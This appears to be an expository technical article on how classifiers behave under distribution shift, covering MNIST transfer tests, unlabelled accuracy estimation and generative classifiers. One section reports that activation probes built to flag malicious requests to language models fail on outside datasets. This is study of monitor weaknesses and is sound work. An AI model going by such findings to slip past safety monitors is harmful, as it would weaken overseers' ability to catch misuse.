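A transfer test shows how a trained classifier handles new data by running it on another dataset without retraining it. The test gives an accuracy if the new images have labels from the same list, and otherwise gives only the network's outputs. Accuracy is informative only under covariate shift. A digit network's accuracy on photographs of dogs is zero by definition, so the useful measure is how many of the photographs a detector rejects.

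### Digit networks on other digits

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, made a coloured test set called MNIST-M by blending MNIST digits with random patches of colour photographs. In each colour channel, the new pixel is

|digit − photograph|

The black background of a digit leaves the photograph unchanged, and solid ink inverts it. On a scale from 0 to 1, inversion changes a channel value of 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.8, but leaves 0.5 unchanged. The digit is therefore dark where the photograph is bright, bright where it is dark, and nearly invisible where it is mid-gray.

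Ganin and Lempitsky considered MNIST-M digits only slightly harder for a person to read, but their MNIST-trained network classified 57.5% of them correctly. A network trained on MNIST-M reached 98.9%, so the images contain enough information to identify almost every digit. *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* (2016) reports a similar figure, 52.2%, for an MNIST-trained network.

In *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024) trained a modified LeNet on MNIST, then tested it on SVHN's house numbers, which they first converted to grayscale, and on USPS, a set of grayscale handwritten digits.

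| Test images | Accuracy of an MNIST-trained network | Year |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 98.8% | 2024 |
| MNIST-M | 57.5% | 2014 |
| MNIST-M | 52.2% | 2016 |
| USPS | 43.1% | 2024 |
| SVHN, converted to gray | 23.7% | 2024 |

None of these tests isolates the effect of colour. The house numbers were grey when the network received them, so colour cannot explain the lowest figure. MNIST-M changes colour, texture and contrast at once. A set of plain red digits on black would be a better test of colour alone.

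The USPS result is surprising because Choi and colleagues describe USPS and MNIST as the most similar of their three datasets. Framing may partly explain it. MNIST's 20-pixel digits have a margin around them, but Choi and colleagues do not mention a margin when they describe rescaling all images to 28 by 28 pixels. If the USPS digits filled the frame, they would be up to 40% larger than the training digits. Results for this pair of datasets are also hard to compare between papers. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) describes one protocol that uses all the images and another that samples 2,000 from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS.

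Accuracy also depends on the direction of transfer. A network that Choi and colleagues trained on house numbers classified 57.1% of MNIST digits correctly, while one trained on MNIST classified only 23.7% of house numbers correctly. Ganin and Lempitsky had earlier found 59.2% accuracy for transfer from house numbers to MNIST. They expected this direction to work better because house numbers are more varied.

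Some papers report much higher accuracy on SVHN for networks whose labelled training data came only from MNIST. *Adaptation Across Extreme Variations using Unlabeled Domain Bridges* (2019) reports figures from 71% to 81%. But those networks also trained on unlabelled SVHN images, so the figures measure how well a network adapts to SVHN, not how well a network trained only on MNIST handles it.

### Probes on language models

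Transfer tests outside vision have shown a larger drop. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to separate malicious requests from harmless ones using a language model's internal activations. They trained two probes for each of seven language models, taking the harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

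| Test requests | Kind | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training datasets | both | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| AdvBench | malicious | 0.4% to 43.4% |
| HarmBench | malicious | 0% to 30.5% |

Each of the three outside datasets contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so 50% is not a useful baseline for accuracy. A probe that labelled every request harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. One probe came close to this, with 89.8% on Dolly, 1.2% on AdvBench and 0% on HarmBench.

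The held-out requests could not reveal the problem. All the harmless requests came from one dataset and all the malicious ones from another, so a probe could score almost 100% by telling the two datasets apart.

### Why confidence does not reveal the drop

Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled coloured digits. The digit network's mean confidence on them is 97%, but its true accuracy, which the developer does not know, is 60%.

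If the network were calibrated on these images, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy. It would correctly classify 80% of the images to which it assigned 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Developers can improve calibration on familiar data by dividing the logits by a constant chosen on labelled images (temperature scaling), but a constant that suits grey digits may not suit coloured ones.

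*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, for the finding that networks calibrated on their training distribution are seldom calibrated on a new one. Garg and colleagues support this with their own digit experiment, in which they trained a fully connected network on MNIST and tested it on USPS, SVHN and QMNIST, Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST. Mean confidence differed from accuracy by 21.2 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 after temperature scaling. QMNIST is almost the same as MNIST, so the gaps on USPS and SVHN were probably larger than these averages.

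Later studies found the same weakness in other settings. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that calibration error rose greatly when ImageNet networks were given artistic renditions of familiar objects, and on RxRx1, a set of cell images. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), mean confidence became a worse guide to performance as the mix of predicted labels changed. A method that compared the outputs with the label frequencies in the training data was less affected, and most of its errors were below 10 points. This method seems safest when the true label frequencies stay roughly the same.

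Even with labels, a loss based on probabilities can rank checkpoints differently than accuracy does. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on out-of-distribution data had one of the worst perplexities on that data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, that example adds 13.8 to the total loss.

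### Why more unlabelled images do not help

With 10,000 images, chance has almost no effect on the mean confidence. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error of their mean is 0.08 points. A million images would reduce this to 0.008 points, but the estimate would still be 37 points too high.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in general. They assume the developer knows the distribution of familiar images and labels perfectly, and also the distribution of the new images, but not p(y|x) for the new images. They show that the developer can work out the accuracy of every classifier only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow just one version of p(y|x).

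The proof takes two versions, A and B, both consistent with everything the developer knows. For simplicity, there are two labels. Wherever A and B differ, let the classifier predict the label that is less likely under A than under B, so that its error rate is higher under A. The images and the classifier's outputs are the same under both versions, so no calculation based on them can give the correct error rate for both.

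For example, suppose that half the training digits are 1s and half are 7s. One in five of each is an ambiguous stroke, and the network labels all of these 7. It reads the clear digits correctly, so its error rate is 10%. The new images turn out to be 64% clear 1s, 16% clear 7s and 20% ambiguous strokes. Two explanations fit these numbers:

- People write as before, but 80% of the digits are now 1s. Then 80% of the ambiguous strokes are 1s, and the error rate is 16%.
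- The mix of shapes has changed, but an ambiguous stroke is still equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The error rate is then still 10%.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, but their claim that the two explanations imply different error rates for every classifier is too strong. If the curves have means of −1 and 1 and are equally common in training, a classifier that divides them at zero has an error rate of 15.9% under both explanations. The impossibility result still holds, because it only requires the rates to differ for some classifiers.

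Assumptions about the shift can make it possible to estimate a network's error on new images. If p(y|x) stays the same, the developer can estimate this error from labelled familiar images by giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Suppose a network misreads 4% of digits written in thick pen and 1% of those written in thin pen. If the share written in thick pen rises from 50% to 80%, the expected error rises from 2.5% to 3.4%.

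Importance weighting works only if every kind of new image also occurs in the familiar data. Each image's weight is p(x) under the new data divided by p(x) under the familiar data, so the denominator is zero for a coloured digit if the familiar data contains none.

The same limits apply to newer methods. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that p(y|x) does not change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, even perfect knowledge of the new inputs does not determine the scores of the true labels unless the shift is restricted.

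### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works well in practice, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Run the network on labelled familiar images that it did not train on, and measure its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of these images below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the network on the new images, and use the share above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

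Suppose the network misreads 2% of familiar digits, and 2% of familiar digits have a confidence below 90%. The threshold is then 90%. If 15% of the new digits fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. This estimate is correct if the number of correctly read images below the threshold equals the number of misread images above it, so the images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the network misreads.

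ATC's average error on the three digit sets was between 2.4 and 5.0 points, depending on the version. It was much less accurate when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as animal species absent from training. On four datasets of this type, the average error of one version ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, though ATC still did better than the other methods compared.

ATC would also fail for the 10,000 coloured digits. If 30% or more of them had a confidence below 90%, the mean confidence would be below 97%. The mean is not that low, so fewer than 30% are below the threshold, and ATC's estimate of accuracy is above 70%, which is at least 10 points too high.

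ATC's estimate of accuracy can also be far too low. In the earlier example of the pure red 7, the label stayed the same but the confidence fell from 99.99% to 86%. If every digit changed in this way, accuracy would stay the same, but ATC with a threshold of 90% would estimate it as zero.

ATC's single threshold may suit some classes better than others, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) applied ATC to language models and found that the results varied widely with the score used in place of confidence. A developer without labels from the new data would struggle to know which score to choose.

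### Agreement between networks

Another way to estimate the error rate on new images is to train two networks on the same data from different random starts and take the share of those images on which they disagree. On Garg and colleagues' digit sets, this estimate was off by 24.4 percentage points on average, even more than the estimate from mean confidence.

The method underestimates the error when the networks make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often do. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The paper found that 97.5% of model pairs agreed more often than that when both models were wrong, and one closely related pair agreed 97% of the time.

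Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use agreement less directly in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. For many changes of dataset, plotting each network's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data gives points close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks also follows a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can find this second line without labels for the new data, then use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

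The lines are straight after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line was

new = 0.870 × familiar − 0.239

A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.645. The line converts this to 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy. The line for the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the error is less than one percentage point.

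Baek and colleagues' more accurate version also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with the others, and it needs at least three networks. On eight shifts where the points followed a line, its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and on seven it was at most about 2. On two shifts where the points did not follow a line, photographs from wildlife cameras and images of cancer tissue, its error was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 12 for ATC.

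With this method, the developer can check without labels whether the agreement points follow a line. If they are scattered, the estimate is unreliable. The developer can also use saved checkpoints from a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. In two tests, this gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points. However, the match between the two lines has been observed but not proved, and Garg and colleagues' impossibility result applies to this method too.

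*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes a case in which a line is misleading. Some of its models had collapsed to giving the same answer for every input. Two networks that classify digits and always answer 1 agree on every image in any dataset, whatever their accuracy. If the classes are very unequal in size, such models can even appear to be among the most accurate.

Agreement may be more reliable for ranking than for estimating accuracy. On the two datasets where *ODP-Bench* found poor calibration, agreement still ranked performance well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But a developer cannot tell from a good ranking whether the best network classifies 90% or 60% of the coloured digits correctly.

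### What 200 labels add

For the 10,000 coloured digits, the simplest solution is to label a random sample. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error with 200 labels is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. If the network reads 120 of the 200 correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%. This is not very precise, but it rules out the 97% suggested by mean confidence. Halving the standard error would take 800 labels. For individual digits, 200 labels are too few, because each digit would have only about 20 examples and a standard error of about 11 points.

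The sample has to be random. If the developer labels only the images with the lowest confidence, the result will probably underestimate the accuracy on the full set.

Once some images are labelled, the developer can also use the unlabelled ones to estimate accuracy. They can measure how far mean confidence exceeds accuracy in the labelled sample, 37 points in this example, and subtract that gap from the mean confidence of all 10,000 images. If confidence partly predicts which images the network classifies correctly, a weighted version of this correction gives a more precise estimate than the sample alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between confidence and correctness, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 3.0 points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) develops another way to combine the two kinds of data.

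### A procedure for testing a digit network

Before measuring accuracy on the new images, the developer should check how the program prepares them. Size, margins, brightness range, number of channels and whether the ink is light or dark can differ between datasets. The developer can test the preparation code by running the original MNIST digits through it. If accuracy falls well below the usual 99%, the preparation is at fault. The developer should also look at some of the prepared images, because conversion to gray can erase a red digit on a green background.

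The next step is to label a random sample of the new digits and report the network's accuracy on it, with the standard error. The report should also give the accuracy of always answering with the most common digit, which can exceed 10% if some digits are more common than others. How often the network predicts each digit is also worth checking. Choi and colleagues' MNIST-trained network predicted 1 more often than any other digit, even after they adapted it to house numbers.

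A detector's performance should be reported separately from the network's accuracy. Suppose a detector accepts 5,000 of the 10,000 coloured digits, and the network classifies 4,500 of them correctly. Accuracy on the accepted images is then 90%, compared with 60% overall, but the detector has also rejected 1,500 digits that the network classified correctly. If the developer measured only how well the detector separates coloured digits from gray ones, a detector would score best by rejecting all 10,000 coloured digits, including the 6,000 that the network classified correctly.

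The tests should include both kinds of shift, separately and together:

| Test images | Shift | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| New gray digits | none intended | accuracy and share accepted |
| Coloured digits | covariate | accuracy overall, share accepted and accuracy on accepted images |
| Gray photographs | mainly semantic | share accepted |
| Colour photographs | both | share accepted |

Together, these sets would reveal a detector that responds only to colour, because it would accept the gray photographs and reject even the coloured digits that the network classifies correctly.

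## Robustness to a change and detection of it

A digit network that ignores colour completely can read a red 7 correctly. Ignoring colour makes the network robust to this change but also prevents it from detecting the change, because its features contain no information about the ink's colour.

A correct label requires much less than this. It depends only on which logit is largest, so a network can label both digits 7 while some of its features still differ. Whether robustness and detection conflict depends on what the developer wants to distinguish:

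| Aim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Accept gray and red 7s, reject the dog | One score that responds to shape but not colour |
| Accept gray 7s, reject red 7s and the dog | One score that responds to both shape and colour |
| Read the red 7, report its colour and reject the dog | Two scores, one for shape and one for colour |

A single score with one threshold cannot achieve the third aim, because it either accepts the red 7 without a warning or rejects it along with the dog. The colour score also needs an input that still contains the colour, such as the raw pixels.

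Developers have to decide which changes the system should flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* describes a range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. A pure red 7 on black is still readable after conversion to gray, but the same 7 on medium green disappears. The system should read the 7 on black and flag the one on green, although only the colours changed in both.

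Training one output for both robustness and detection can create a conflict that two outputs would avoid. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) calls this the sensitive-robust dilemma. According to its theorem, the effect of the outlier-exposure loss can spread from images of new classes to altered images of familiar classes if the two kinds of image are similar enough. This is consistent with the lower accuracy that Li and colleagues found on altered images.

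A separate density model can provide the second score, but it may miss some changes. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports results for a flow called CovariateFlow, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data. In one set of results, the AUROC was 100% for added Gaussian noise but only 16% for Gaussian blur. Most blurred photographs therefore scored as more familiar than the originals, which is consistent with the tendency of other density models to score smooth images as more familiar.

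### When colour predicts the label

A network trained on gray digits has no reason to use colour. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, created the opposite case with a dataset called Colored MNIST:

1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%.
3. They coloured images with label 1 red and the others green, then swapped the colour of 20% of images in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set.

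Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three sets. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray versions | 73.5% | 73.0% |
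| Best possible using only shape | 75% | 75% |

Relying on colour is the best strategy for the training data. Averaged over the two training sets, colour is right 85% of the time. When colour and shape suggest different labels, colour is right in

0.85 × 0.25 / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 65%

of cases. An ideal classifier would therefore always follow colour, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. The ordinary network's 87.4% exceeds this ideal, so it probably memorised some of the training labels.

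A detector would help little here, because the test set contains the same combinations of shape and colour as the training set, only in different proportions. Colour and shape suggest the same label in 67.5% of training images and 30% of test images, so even a detector that knew both distributions would have an AUROC of only about 69% on single images. The larger change is in p(y|x), so this is neither a covariate shift nor a semantic shift. When colour and shape suggest the same label, the ideal classifier is 94% confident, but it is correct on only 25% of those images in the test set.

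Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in both training sets. A classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in one set and 90% confident in the other, so no single version is optimal in both. A classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in each. The method therefore penalises the use of colour, but it needs the link between colour and label to vary between training sets. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if colour and label are perfectly linked throughout the training data, the data do not show whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours.

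Invariant risk minimization is unreliable even with suitable data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the method's practical version on Colored MNIST. The failures were more evident when colour was the feature with the stable link to the label. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues tested the method on their own coloured digits and found it no better than ordinary training, while a network given gray versions of the digits worked perfectly.

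Galstyan and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, which penalises any information about colour in the features beyond what the label reveals. They trained networks to distinguish 5s, 6s and 9s, with two colours for each digit. Each "colour" was a random set of 50 channel values. They then tested the networks on digits in the training colours, in six new colours, and with the training colours swapped between digits.

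| How they chose the network | Same colours | New colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the same colours | 100% | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| Best accuracy on new colours | 96.0% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

With three digits, guessing gives about 33%. Both rows come from the same method, and only labelled digits in new colours showed which network was robust. Galstyan and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the robust network without such digits. If the penalty succeeds completely, the features of a 5 no longer depend on which training colour it has. The network then classifies digits with swapped colours correctly, but a score based on its features cannot detect the swap.

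### Different digits with the same logits

A classifier can ignore colour without harm when the label depends only on shape. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that a network's logits can also be unaffected by changes that alter the correct label.

A network that turns 784 pixel values into ten logits has to give many different images the same logits. To find out whether those images show the same digit, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs. Ten of the outputs serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They then combined pairs of images:

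1. Run the network on one image, such as a 7, and keep its logits.
2. Run it on another image, such as a 3, and keep the unused outputs.
3. Put the two sets of outputs together and run the network backwards.

The resulting image looks like a 3 but has exactly the same logits as the real 7, so its confidence, energy and every other score based on logits are also the same. The method also worked on ImageNet, where it left all 1,000 logits unchanged. Jacobsen and colleagues could not run an ordinary 152-layer ResNet backwards, but they got a similar result by adjusting images over 3,000 steps until the logits nearly matched.

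Such images may be very rare in practice. The combined images would follow the distribution of the training data only if the logits and the unused outputs were independent. A density model might therefore reject some of them, even though the logits alone do not show that they are unusual.

The unused outputs also contained information about the label. A second classifier trained on them misclassified 0.34% of MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. Cross-entropy rewards information about the label in the logits, but does not penalise the same information in the unused outputs. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore changed the loss. In their version, the second classifier learns to predict the label from the unused outputs, while the network learns to make it fail. Another term fits a density to the unused outputs and encourages them to be independent of the logits.

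With this loss, the error from the unused outputs rose to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed at 0.38%. Replacing the unused outputs now changed a digit's style but not its identity. Jacobsen and colleagues say they removed most of the label information, but the evidence is weak, since guessing would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, an error of 27.7% means the unused outputs still contain at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits.

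Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the loss on digits with an added shortcut. In one dataset, the position of a single pixel on the left border identified the digit during training, but the test images had no such pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, but the test images had randomly assigned textures. All the networks had training errors below 1%. The table gives their test errors.

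| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports that the new loss improved on the ResNet by about 38 and 28 percentage points. For the same invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. These are still large gains, but the networks continued to rely on the shortcuts.

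An invertible network could provide the two scores needed for the red 7. Its logits give the label, and the density of the outputs not used for classification could reveal an unusual colour. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test whether such a network can detect unfamiliar images.

Some training for robustness makes excessive invariance worse. It teaches a network to give the same label to every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Changing a few pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. If the changed image lies within that distance, the network learns to ignore the difference. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

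Networks can also respond too strongly to changes that leave the label the same. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections between units were strongly active for each class, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. For a 50-layer ResNet, the average difference was 0.227 on ImageNet photographs and 0.078 on ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of familiar objects. If the network had been invariant to style, the difference would have changed little. The comparison is rough because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The measure also describes whole classes, so it cannot flag a single image, and they do not propose it as a detector.

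### Classifiers that model the input

A conditional generative model estimates p(x|y), the density of an image x given each label y. If the labels are equally common, the model predicts the label with the highest density, and the average density over all labels is p(x). One model can therefore provide both a label and a measure of how familiar the image is. It also cannot simply discard colour or texture, as an ordinary classifier can.

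Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested this idea with a version of the Glow flow. Trained only to maximise likelihood, it classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. One reason is that the label accounts for little of the likelihood. At 3.47 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, a photograph takes about 10,700 bits to encode, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to reduces that by at most 3.3 bits. Adding a separate classification loss raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.2% but slightly lowered the likelihood.

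Fetaya and colleagues tested the density by blending pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A half-and-half blend of a 7 and a 3 is not a normal digit, so a good model should reject it. On MNIST, the model accepted every blend in only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend in every pair, although the same threshold rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. On average, it assigned the blends a slightly higher probability than the photographs.

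Deliberate attacks gave a similar contrast. One attack starts from an image of the wrong class and moves towards the target image, while keeping the wrong label and an acceptable density. Within the distance limits that Fetaya and colleagues set, it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST. But a simpler version of the attack, which could pass through improbable images on the way, produced undetected errors for 36% to 43% of MNIST digits.

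To explain the difference between the datasets, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with gray CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it accepted blends of these images as readily as blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. The backgrounds therefore caused the difference, not the difficulty of the labels. Once the digit is known, most pixels of an ordinary MNIST image are easy to predict, while a photographic background remains highly uncertain. Variation in the background dominates the likelihood and hides the small differences that determine the label.

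Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a nearly exact density model can make confident errors on probable-looking images. The proof relies on how quickly volume grows with radius in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2,400. A region of confident errors can therefore contain almost no probability and still be close to a large share of familiar images.

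*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports more encouraging results on ordinary shifts. For images, they used a diffusion model that takes a label as input. They added noise to an image, used the model to predict the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they used a language model that starts from a label and predicts the words that follow.

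The table gives accuracy on shifted data or, for the datasets marked with an asterisk, on the group of examples where the classifier does worst. The middle column includes ordinary training and three methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading features.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds* | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
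| Hair colour, where gender is misleading* | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from a later period* | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments* | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The gains range from half a point to more than 46 points. On data like the training set, the generative classifier was the most accurate on three tasks, but its accuracy on comments was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. The generative classifier is also slow. Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 samples of noise for each label on the two-class image tasks, so the same procedure would take 1,000 passes through the network to classify one handwritten digit.

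One proposed explanation is that an ordinary classifier has little left to learn once a shortcut gives it the right answer for most training examples, whereas a generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input. Adding a term for p(x) to an ordinary text classifier left its accuracy on the worst group at about 35%. Only training on p(x|y) raised it to 61.4%. Making ordinary image classifiers larger did not close the gap with generative ones either.

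Li, Kumar and Pathak also show when a generative classifier loses its advantage. In their example, a reliable feature is centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with standard deviation σ, while a misleading feature matches the label 90% of the time. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, fits a normal distribution to each class. It weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, and values of −1 and +1 for the misleading feature, the weights are

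2/σ² for the reliable feature and 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 for the misleading one.

At σ = 0.15, the reliable feature has a weight of 89, so a misleading second feature almost never changes the label. At σ = 0.6, the weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier mislabels about 37% of the examples in which the second feature is misleading. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments with limited data, the generative method did better than logistic regression on these examples at σ = 0.15 but worse at σ = 0.6.

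Colored MNIST is an even harder case, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. By Bayes' rule, an exact model of p(x|y) gives the same p(y|x) as an ideal discriminative classifier. It would therefore also rely on colour, and its accuracy would fall from 85% on the training data to 10% on the test data.

### Good labels from a poor density

The results of Fetaya and colleagues and of Li, Kumar and Pathak are compatible, partly because deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary shifts. The results also concern different uses of the density. A classifier chooses a label by comparing p(x|y) across labels for the same image, so an error that multiplies all these densities by the same factor does not change its choice. That error does not cancel out when a detector compares densities across images to judge whether an image is familiar.

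Li, Kumar and Pathak give a construction that makes this precise. Take any generative classifier and replace each of its densities with

λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

where p_other is any other density and λ is between 0 and 1. If the labels are equally common, the predicted label stays the same for every image. But when λ is close to zero, the total density is almost entirely p_other. If p_other is a density of dog photographs, the model can classify digits as accurately as before and still rank the dog as more familiar than any of them.

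A model handles the red 7 best if it treats colour as independent of the digit and assigns low probability to coloured ink. Red ink then lowers the density by the same factor under all ten labels, so the model still predicts 7, and the drop in p(x) reveals the unfamiliar colour. High accuracy on gray digits does not show that a model behaves this way, so a developer would have to check both its predicted labels and its densities on coloured digits.
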